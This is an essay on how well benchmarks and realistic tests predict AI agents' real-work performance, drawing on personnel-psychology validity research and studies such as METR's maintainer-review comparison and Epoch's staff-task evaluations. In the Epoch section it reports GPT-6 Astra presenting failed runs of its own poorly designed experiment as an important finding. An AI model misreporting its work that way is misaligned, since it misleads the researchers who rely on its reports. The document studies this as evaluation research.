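Realistic tasks are expensive to create and grade. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on their eight tasks, including about $13,000 for 110 hours of experts' time. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that writing GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000. They had a language model write questions for a similar range of occupations for less than $1,000, though they accept that GDPval's tasks are higher in quality and closer to what workers deliver.

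Synthetic questions may still be useful for finding out which model is better. Wan and colleagues compared them with real users' questions about the same 20 kinds of work activity. Ten models ranked fairly similarly on the two sets, with an average correlation of 0.67. But both sets were questions for a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether synthetic tasks would rank agents correctly.

A program can check the export repair in seconds, but GDPval has an expert compare the model's work with a human's, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time and was much cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute.

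Realistic tests are also hard for others to repeat. Hua and Lian published their results and a fictional sample company, but not the pharmaceutical company or its documents. They started every attempt from identical files and let nothing change while the agent worked. This made the comparison cleaner but the test less realistic, because real colleagues edit files. Kwa and colleagues made a similar compromise when they mostly avoided tasks that penalize a single mistake, partly because timing people on them would have been more expensive.

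### Simple tests or realistic ones?

David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, discusses these compromises in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He describes a trade-off between realism and detailed understanding. Simple, systematic tests can show exactly which skill an agent lacks, while success on a realistic test is easier to interpret because the agent has done something people recognize from their own work.

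The host, Daniel Filan, sets out the argument that researchers should reduce a task to the simplest version that still requires the ability in question, so that they know what a score measures. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines why small models repeat an action they have just seen fail, is a good example of research that needed such a simple task. The researchers had to show a model the same action followed by a report of failure, a report of success or no report. Existing agent benchmarks don't offer these alternatives, and writing them by hand could have let the researchers' expectations influence the results, so they built a simple simulated office that generates all three.

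Another, more realistic test has the model repair programs. Real error messages quote the faulty line of code, so the model sees its own mistake again just before it tries to fix it. The researchers might not have thought to include this detail in the office test.

Rein leans toward realism, partly because neural networks seem inconsistent and can do impressive things while failing at others that look easier. If so, even a careful set of simple tests may not show clearly what an agent can do. Rein thinks it may be better to look at broad results that bear directly on decisions, such as whether a system is safe to deploy.

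Filan raises the possibility that agents' average results across many messy tasks might be regular even if their results on each task are not. The steady growth of time horizons is some evidence for this. Filan draws an analogy with the history of the thermometer, when scientists wanted a fixed point for the temperature scale. They tried removing air bubbles from water and boiling it in very smooth containers, but this made the boiling less predictable, and the water could get well above 100°C before it boiled. Steam turned out to have a steady temperature, partly because ordinary air contains dust.

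Rein's argument is convincing for decisions about deployment, but less so for finding out why agents fail. If an agent handles the customer's complaint well, the company learns something useful about work it needs done, but if the agent fails, the score doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. A failure on a simple test is easy to explain, but a success may mean little outside the test. Experiments like Hua and Lian's partly solve this by starting with realistic work and changing one part of it. However, they explain only the effect of that part, and each new comparison requires more testing.

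## Do more realistic tests predict people's job performance better?

Employers face a similar choice between simple and realistic tests. They can give applicants a reasoning test or have them do part of the job. Personnel psychologists have compared these options for decades, and they can check the scores against the later job performance of the applicants who are hired.

### Checking a test against the job

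In a predictive study, a software company might give the export repair to everyone who applies for a programming job, hire some of them, and ask supervisors a year later to rate the new hires' work. The correlation between the test scores and these ratings, which are called the criterion, is the test's criterion validity. In a concurrent study, the company's existing programmers take the test and their supervisors rate them at about the same time. About 80% of the studies in the field's meta-analyses are concurrent, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

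Even good tests correlate only modestly with job performance. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.33, the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker about 61% of the time. At a correlation of 0.54, the figure is 68%.

Measurement error makes correlations look smaller than they are:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R(test) × R(criterion))

Each R is a reliability between 0 and 1. Psychologists have often assumed a reliability of about 0.60 for one supervisor's ratings, so even a perfect test would correlate with those ratings at only √0.60, or about 0.77. To estimate how well a test predicts performance itself, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of the performance measure. They usually don't correct for the test's own errors, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

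The accuracy of the correction depends on the reliability figure. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts reliability at 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs and advises against using one average for all jobs. An observed correlation of 0.26 rises to 0.34 with a reliability of 0.60, but only to 0.32 with a reliability of 0.68. Less reliable ratings therefore lead to larger corrections, and a cautious researcher should choose the higher reliability.

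Supervisor ratings also have weaknesses that this formula can't fix. Sackett and colleagues complain that studies often don't explain whether "performance" includes helping colleagues or only doing one's own tasks. Counting output avoids some of these problems. Among supermarket cashiers, items processed per minute in one week correlated at 0.80 with the same measure in another week, and an average over four weeks had a reliability of 0.95. But items per minute doesn't measure how cashiers treat customers.

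Hiring hides part of the correlation too. People with low scores rarely get the job, so nobody rates their work, and the people who remain differ less in their scores. This is range restriction. If the company hired on the test alone, the correction is

r(corrected) = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If employees' scores vary 70% as much as applicants' scores, U is 1.43 and a correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.45. If they vary 90% as much, it becomes 0.36. Other formulas apply when the company also used interviews or references, as nearly all companies do.

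### Why the estimate for work samples fell

In a work sample test, an applicant performs part of the job under standard conditions. In 1984, Hunter and Hunter estimated that scores on these tests correlated at 0.54 with supervisor ratings, slightly higher than the correlation for cognitive ability tests. Schmidt and Hunter gave the same figure in *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (1998), a widely cited summary of 85 years of research. For a long time, the most realistic kind of test therefore also seemed to be the best predictor of job performance.

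Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) re-examined the earlier literature in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* and found serious problems. Hunter and Hunter had not listed the studies they used. An influential 1974 review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which exaggerates a correlation. Leaving out the middle third would raise a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.39, according to the range restriction formula.

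In other studies, the people who rated job performance had also run the work sample test or knew the scores. Six correlations that had this problem averaged 0.69. A supervisor who has just watched someone repair a machine well will probably rate that person's work highly, whether or not the person usually repairs machines well.

After excluding such studies, Roth and colleagues found an average observed correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable ratings. The corrected correlation was 0.31 for studies published after 1982 and 0.40 for earlier ones. The results hardly changed when job performance was measured more objectively instead of by ratings, and the complexity of the job made no clear difference.

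In 2022 Sackett and colleagues published revised estimates for most of the tests that employers use, and their figure for work samples was also 0.33. Their main argument concerned range restriction, but that probably explains little of the fall from Hunter and Hunter's 0.54. Roth and colleagues had reached 0.33 seventeen years earlier with the same kind of correction for unreliable ratings that Hunter and Hunter used, so better data seem to account for most of the fall.

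Range restriction affects the estimate for cognitive ability much more, which fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Researchers can calculate U only by comparing applicants with employees, so most values come from predictive studies. Sackett and colleagues object that earlier meta-analyses also applied these values to concurrent studies. In a concurrent study, the company hired its employees by some method other than the test. Hiring by that method barely narrows the range of test scores unless the method and the test correlate at about 0.70 or more, and different kinds of test almost always correlate at less than 0.50. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction when they had no sound basis for one.

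### Objections to the new estimates

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that this goes too far, because the amount of restriction differs between tests. Employees' scores vary about 90% as much as applicants' scores on personality tests, but only about 70% as much on ability tests, so leaving out the correction would understate the predictive power of ability tests more. The paper also cites older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar correlations, which would be surprising if range restriction were much worse in predictive studies.

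That evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of study also differ in other ways. For example, applicants have more reason than employees to try hard and to fake their answers.

Oh and colleagues' best point may be that concurrent studies can never meet the standard of proof for a correction, because they don't include applicants and so can't supply the necessary figures. They suggest using national data on applicants, reduced by about 10% because the applicants for any one job are more alike. Sackett and colleagues reply that the effects would be large only if companies had hired using something very similar to the test and rejected at least nine applicants in ten. They accept that an uncorrected figure is probably too low, but prefer it to an unjustified correction.

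The two values of U above give a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.45 for work samples. Only one of the correlations that Roth and colleagues collected came from job applicants, so nobody can say with much confidence where the true value lies in that range.

Whether realistic tests predict performance better than abstract ones also depends on how this dispute is resolved. If range restriction is strong for ability tests but not for work samples, the validity estimate for ability tests would rise from 0.31 to about 0.42, above that for work samples. But more recent data give a lower estimate. Sackett and colleagues describe an analysis of 113 studies from this century that found a validity of only 0.23 for ability tests after correcting for unreliable ratings and range restriction. One proposed explanation is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where performance depends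 more on how people treat one another.

### Job-specific tests and general ones

The revised estimates from 2022 are below. The last column gives the value that the validity should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
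| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Assessment center | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Situational judgment test of knowledge | none | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Sackett and colleagues later raised the estimate for assessment centers, which use simulated work exercises, to 0.33. They did so because employers use these centers mainly for management jobs, and supervisors' ratings of managers are especially unreliable.

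Tests with content from a particular job predict performance in that job best. This fits Wernimont and Campbell's 1968 argument, described in the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), that employers should rely less on "signs", such as a high score for reasoning, and more on samples of the behavior the job requires. The best sample is what someone has already done in a similar job, and a simulation is a substitute when someone lacks that experience.

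But within the job-specific group, more realistic tests don't consistently predict performance better. Structured interviews have the highest average. In these interviews, every applicant answers the same questions, often about how they handled a past situation, and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. Describing how you once dealt with an angry customer is much less like the job than dealing with one. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different jobs and applicants. Interviews also vary more between settings, so a cautious employer might reasonably prefer a work sample, which has a slightly better low value.

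Work samples also overlap with ability tests. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between them, and adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by only 0.06. They couldn't correct either test for range restriction, so that gain is uncertain.

### Physical and psychological fidelity

Psychologists distinguish between a simulation's physical and psychological fidelity. Physical fidelity is how closely it reproduces the job's equipment, surroundings and actions, while psychological fidelity is how closely it matches the knowledge, judgments and decisions the job requires. Running the messy task in an exact copy of the company's email program would add physical fidelity. Even a paper version gains psychological fidelity if the applicant has to work out whether the report or the customer is wrong.

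Situational judgment tests have little physical fidelity. According to Lievens and Motowidlo, they present work situations, usually in writing, and candidates choose from a list of responses instead of acting. Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter tried this format in 1990 on managers at telecommunications companies, and scores correlated at roughly 0.3 with supervisors' ratings. Motowidlo and Tippins found an average predictive validity of 0.25 in their 1993 follow-up, *Further studies of the low-fidelity simulation*. That is almost the same as the observed 0.26 for work samples, which cost far more to run.

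Unlike these studies, *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations* (Lievens and Patterson, 2011) gave the same people a more realistic test for comparison. It followed 196 doctors who had applied to train as family doctors in the UK and had taken a written test of clinical knowledge, a situational judgment test, and an assessment center with simulated consultations. All three predicted later job performance. Adding the situational judgment test to the knowledge test improved the prediction, and adding the assessment center improved it further.

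The assessment center improved the prediction slightly, explaining about 2% more of the variation in supervisors' ratings. Lievens and Patterson also found that the knowledge test predicted performance only through its link to scores on the situational judgment test. This may be because medical knowledge helps doctors at work mainly by helping them see what to do in a particular situation.

A much larger study of the same selection system is less favorable to realism. Tiffin, Morley and colleagues (2024), in *New evidence on the validity of the selection methods for recruitment*, used data on 32,215 applicants and a different criterion, a later exam in which trainees see simulated patients. If resemblance were what mattered most, the assessment center should have predicted this exam best, since both used actors as patients. It predicted it worst:

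| Test | Content | Correlation with the exam | Weight when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 97 written questions | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Situational judgment | 50 written scenarios | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Assessment center | Three consultations and a written exercise | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Most applicants never took the exam, so Tiffin and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically. The weights were nearly the same without those estimates.

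Low reliability probably explains much of the result. When applicants took different versions of the assessment center, their scores correlated at only about 0.50. By the attenuation formula, a perfectly reliable version would have correlated with the exam at 0.39 / √0.50, or 0.55, about the same as the situational judgment test. Realistic exercises take a long time, so a candidate can do only a few, and one awkward patient may lead to a bad score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the center would need about four times as many exercises to reach a reliability of 0.80. Tiffin and colleagues suggest using more and shorter exercises, which would make each one somewhat less realistic.

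The assessment center was more useful for weaker candidates. Among those in the bottom quarter on the written tests, the center had about as much weight in the prediction as either test. It might therefore make sense to use realistic tests only for borderline candidates. Earlier researchers had estimated that abolishing the center would save about £3 million over three years.

It can also be hard to tell what a realistic exercise measures. Assessors usually score candidates on separate qualities, such as communication and planning. But *The Expert Assessor Perspective on Assessment Center Taxonomies* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which these qualities accounted for only about 1% and 3% of the variation in ratings. General performance accounted for about half. An employer can still use such a test to choose people, but would learn little about why a candidate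 did badly.

### Sampling situations as well as people

Having few exercises is an example of a problem that the psychologist Egon Brunswik raised in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers took care to study enough people to generalize about people, but they often tested all of them in one or two situations of their own design. Brunswik thought they should sample situations just as carefully, from the environment in which people live. He called this approach representative design, and it concerns representativeness more than realism. In one study, he had a student go about her normal life and, at irregular moments, estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

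Testing more people doesn't make up for having few tasks. If average success rates on a job's tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an overall success rate estimated from 15 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about 8 points (30 / √15), even if ten thousand people take the test.

### The US military's hands-on tests

In the 1980s the US armed forces tried to sample whole jobs in this way. Their Job Performance Measurement project built hands-on tests in which service members did parts of their jobs, such as repairing a radio, while a trained observer marked each step on a checklist. One aim was to find out whether the military's entrance test predicted job performance. The project used the hands-on scores to measure that performance, treating them as a better measure than supervisors' opinions.

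Military jobs have up to 800 tasks, and a test lasting six to eight hours had room for only 15 to 30. For Navy radio operators, researchers compiled a list of 124 tasks from training documents, earlier job analyses and the judgment of experienced supervisors and trainers. They also watched operators at work to make sure the list was complete. Sixteen experts sorted the tasks by similarity, which yielded four areas: handling messages, setting up equipment, maintaining it, and handling secure messages. The researchers also sent a survey to 1,042 operators and experts, asking how important, frequent and complicated each task was and how often people got it wrong. About half gave usable answers. The researchers then picked the most critical tasks from the four areas. Experts replaced four of these, and the final test had 15 tasks.

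The National Research Council would have preferred to sample tasks randomly within each area of the job, because this allows conclusions about the whole job with a known margin of error. Only the Marine Corps did so. The other services feared that a random selection would leave out essential tasks or produce a test that didn't look like the job to Congress. Some researchers also wanted tasks of moderate difficulty, because these spread out people's scores, which gives the entrance test a better chance of correlating with those scores. That is a poor reason to choose them if the goal is to measure accurately how the entrance test correlates with performance on the job.

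The Council offers a simple way to check whether experts chose a typical set of tasks:

z = (average for the chosen tasks − average for all tasks) / (σ / √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation across all the tasks and n is the number chosen. A result beyond 2 in either direction means that random sampling would rarely produce such a set. Applying the formula to the Council's figures for 22 tasks that the Navy's experts chose gives these results:

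| Feature | All 124 tasks | Chosen 22 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who had done the task | 36.2% | 59.7% | 5.1 |
| How often they do it | 3.00 | 3.53 | 3.2 |
| Importance for the mission | 3.42 | 3.54 | 1.0 |
| How often people get it wrong | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.0 |
| How complicated it is | 1.80 | 1.71 | −1.6 |

The experts chose tasks that were far more common than average, but no more important than randomly chosen tasks might have been. A high score on a test made up of these tasks would be good evidence that someone can do the common parts of the job, but weaker evidence that they can do the rare ones.

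Practical limits also reduced fidelity. One test with plenty of physical fidelity covered everything about using a grenade launcher except whether the soldier could hit the target, which is the point of the task. The Navy and Air Force had mechanics explain aloud how they would do some jobs on jet engines, because a real mistake would be expensive. This tested much of the knowledge the job requires but not the manual skill.

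Military studies found only a weak relationship between hands-on test scores and supervisors' opinions. Roth and colleagues report a 1983 validity estimate of 0.27 for military work samples, compared with 0.42 for civilian ones, but found about the same validity for both in their own data. Military hands-on scores were more closely related to cognitive ability, with correlations of up to about 0.48 after correction for range restriction.

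Part of the explanation may be that the measures describe different things. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, which is what they do over months. Most soldiers probably try hard for a few hours while someone watches them, but their supervisors also see whether they check the radio on an ordinary day. Even an exact copy of a task may therefore fail to predict how someone usually does it.

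### What carries over to AI agents

For people, the evidence supports using tests that take their content from the job, require the same judgments, and cover enough different tasks. It gives much less support for spending money on physical detail. A written test of what to do in realistic situations can predict performance about as well as an elaborate simulation.

That last finding is probably the least safe to apply to AI agents. A doctor who can pick the best response to a worried patient can usually also read the notes and remember what the patient said five minutes ago. Tests for people can leave these skills out because nearly every applicant has them. An agent may describe an excellent way to handle a customer's complaint and then fail to open the right spreadsheet. METR found much shorter time horizons for visual computer tasks, which suggests that such gaps can be large. An agent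 may also have seen the written questions in training. Physical fidelity is therefore likely to matter more for agents than for people, especially the fidelity of the software and tools.

Correlations also don't show how much of the work an agent can do, which is what people usually want to know about agents and what they need to know to forecast automation. They show how well a test predicts who will do better, which is mainly what an employer choosing between applicants needs. If three agents score 80%, 60% and 40% on a test but succeed at 40%, 30% and 20% of real assignments, the correlation is perfect, but the test makes each agent look twice as capable as it is. The National Research Council made a similar argument to the military, largely without success, when it asked for scores that would show how competent someone was and not just how they compared with others.

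Employers can also leave some knowledge and skills out of a test because new employees can learn them on the job. A programmer who doesn't know the company's reporting system in January will probably know it by March. An agent that starts each assignment without any memory of the last one still won't know it in March, so a test for that agent has to include what a human applicant could learn later.

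The published validity figures don't transfer to AI agents either. They describe how well test scores predict differences in job performance among human applicants, who vary in ability, experience and effort in fairly stable ways. AI agents are a small group of related systems that developers replace every few months, so a correlation calculated across one year's models may not hold for the next year's. Validation should be easier with agents in one respect, because a company can give the same real assignments to every agent it tests, including the ones with the worst scores. With human applicants, it almost never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job.

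## Do agents' benchmark scores predict how they do at real work?

Researchers have begun to check agents' benchmark scores against real work, as personnel psychologists check hiring tests against job performance. Most of these comparisons involve software work, and agents usually do worse by the standards of real work than you would expect from their scores.

Such a gap can come from the task or from the grading. Real work may be harder than the test tasks, for instance because nobody has picked out the files the agent needs. The people who receive the work may also expect more than an automatic grader checks. An agent might repair the export function so that every test passes, but a colleague might still reject the repair because the code is too convoluted to maintain. Making the task more realistic wouldn't reveal that problem if the grading still relied on the same tests.

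### Would a maintainer accept the work?

In a real open-source project, a solution that passes SWE-bench's tests would also need approval from maintainers, who review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied both the tests and maintainer review to the same solutions. METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had checked for faulty tests. The solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

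The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written solutions that their projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which solutions were human-written. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model would score 100% on this adjusted scale if maintainers accepted its work as often as the human work.

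Across the five models, 56% of attempts passed the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower, or 24 points lower after adjusting for their inconsistency. Even with that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed.

METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the gap, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions. That rate is based on only 47 solutions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also corrects only for good work that maintainers rejected by mistake, not for bad work they accepted by mistake. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and it is too large for these problems to account for all of it.

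Some of the maintainers' objections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, such as that the solution didn't fix the reported problem or that it broke other code. Comparing models by their test scores was also misleading. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus's work, because much of its improvement came from passing tests that Sonnet had failed, but with poor code. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

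METR doesn't conclude that these agents couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient in that respect. It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance was growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores.

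An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used longer tasks. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues that had taken the maintainers of two large projects an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four.

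Four solutions are too few to show that passing work was never acceptable. In the 2026 study, maintainers accepted a little over a third of passing solutions before the adjustment, and at that rate a reviewer would reject four in a row about 15% of the time. But the stricter rule about missing tests doesn't explain the result. Every solution had at least three of the five kinds of problem the researchers looked for, so each would still have had at least two without counting missing tests.

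The 2025 study also gives some idea of how much of the gap came from the tasks. METR had put this model's time horizon at about an hour. On the time-horizon curve with a slope of 1, that predicts 43% success on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% the agent achieved under automatic grading. So the agent did about as well on real issues as on METR's own tasks, and most of the gap appeared only when people read the code. But the margin of error on the 38% is 19 points either way, so the real issues could have been considerably harder than METR's tasks.

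Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers found this problem in only one of the 27 issues where they reviewed failed solutions. With so few issues, the true rate could still be as high as 19%.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That score can't be compared with the acceptance rates in METR's study, because the tasks are different.

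### Freelance projects and an automated judge

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its 240 projects came from freelancers and include architecture, video and product design. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Newer models have probably passed these scores.

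Only part of this rise comes from better models. The three newer models also had better software around them, including a second agent that criticized the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. This setup seems a fair way to find out what agents can do, but it makes the trend harder to interpret.

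The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them. The judge had one setting that controlled how strict it was, which the researchers adjusted until its average matched the human figure for four earlier models. They then applied it to two models it hadn't seen:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
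| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The projects and the agents' work were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the grading. The judge accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects that the human evaluators had rejected. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and agents are still poor at using such programs.

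The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It could help show which model is better, but using it to estimate how much freelance work agents can do would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of two or three. The result also suggests that, when any benchmark is calibrated against real work, a correction that is accurate for this year's agents may fail for the next ones, perhaps because their mistakes are harder to see.

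The projects also cast doubt on task length as a guide to what agents can do outside software. Agents didn't succeed less often on projects that took people longer, and if anything they succeeded slightly more. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. Each model had too few successes for the Center for AI Safety to detect a gentle decline. But on METR's curve with a slope of 1, a task ten times as long has a tenth of the odds of success, and a decline that steep should have been visible.

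### Whose time, and whose judgment?

Kwa and colleagues compared the agents' results on the issues from METR's own code with how long people took on them. Outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, but much less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times.

The predicted success rate depends heavily on whose time is used. If a maintainer needs 30 minutes for a repair, a contractor might need between 2.5 and 9 hours. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the predicted success rate is 67% based on the maintainer's time, and between 10% and 29% based on the contractor's. A company that knows only how long its own staff take could expect far too much of an agent, because the agent, like the contractor, doesn't know the company's code.

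The 2025 comparison seems to conflict with this, because the agent's success on automatic tests was consistent with the maintainers' times. One explanation is that the two projects had good documentation and discussed everything in public, so knowing them well may have saved less time. Another is that people graded the work on METR's own issues, and a program that ran only tests might have given the agents higher scores. METR's study of its own issues can't separate the effect of missing context from that of stricter grading.

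Maintainers' scores agreed with one another much more closely than contractors' did, which is evidence that maintainers should do the grading. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a company would need to average seven or eight contractors' scores to get a score as consistent as one maintainer's. Even that average might be wrong, because contractors may all miss the same thing, such as a rule that the team never wrote down.

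Maintainers aren't always this consistent. In the merge study, they rejected almost a third of the human solutions that their own projects had merged. The decisions were yes-or-no, so a small doubt could lead to rejection, and standards may have changed since the solutions were merged. On average, the same maintainers rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Evaluators would get more stable results by asking maintainers how close the work is to acceptable, as well as whether they would accept it.

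### Epoch AI's own work

The research organization Epoch AI tests agents on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its reviewers grade each result against a rubric that lists what they would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average.

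Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean agents are 65% of the way to automation, because the agents may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who relied on that report would have been better off without it, no matter how many other rubric items it met. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision.

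The October scores agreed with Epoch's benchmark index, which combines results from many tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. The two models were also level on the staff tasks.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and no longer found the agreement. The two newest models again had similar scores on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An employer could not have told from the index alone which of the two was better at those tasks.

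One possible explanation is that the index averages across fields. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics (170) but behind in software engineering (164 to Fable's 167). Two models with the same average could therefore differ in the abilities a particular job needs. But those differences already existed in October, when the two companies' models tied on the staff tasks, so averaging is at most part of the explanation. We also can't tell from one pair of models at one organization how often the index would mislead an employer.

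None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. This is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once agents can do it, agents will always fail the tasks that remain. Epoch's result describes what agents still couldn't do in November 2026, but it doesn't show what share of Epoch's work they could do.

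Whether an agent does well at real work also depends on the standard it is held to. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center. That might have satisfied a company that normally sends such work to contractors, but it would not have satisfied one that expects an employee's judgment.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is another reason for caution about AI judges, since an agent that can't recognize better work can't grade fairly. Such an agent may also stop improving its own work too soon.

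### Measuring people who use AI

A different approach is to measure how much AI helps people do their jobs. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed afterward that it had made them faster.

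The result surprised many people because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The merge study makes the result slightly less surprising, since many of those solutions would have needed more work. But stricter grading doesn't fully explain the slowdown. In the 2025 comparison, which used issues from the same trial, METR estimated that a person could finish the agent's solutions in an average of 42 minutes each, about half the time the original work had taken. If that were the only time the developers had to spend, they should have worked faster with AI. The estimate was rough, and it leaves out the time spent instructing the agent and waiting for it. The developers also worked alongside AI tools, while the agent in the comparison worked alone.

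The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. It has also become hard to repeat. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers kept work out of a newer study because they expected AI to speed it up and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

This selection could hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, AI saves 25% of the developer's time overall. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the study will find no saving. Employers have a similar problem, because they can't see how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

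Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Someone who used to finish three tasks in three hours might now finish all three in 90 minutes by working on them at the same time. If a study recorded 90 minutes for each task, AI would appear to have made the work 50% slower, even though the developer finished it in half the time. METR has therefore been redesigning this kind of study and exploring alternatives, such as automatically analyzing coding agents' transcripts. Transcripts could show what the agents did, but not how long the developer would have taken without them.

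### Why agents are becoming harder to measure

METR's concern, stated in the title of its November 2026 update, is that models' capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Timing the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added is expensive because somebody has to spend days or weeks on them. Some of the new tasks also depend on judgment, so no program can grade them.

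In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. So either the bar is lower than actual usefulness, or METR's staff judged usefulness differently from how they applied the bar. Either way, a few verbal grades are much harder to extrapolate than a time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

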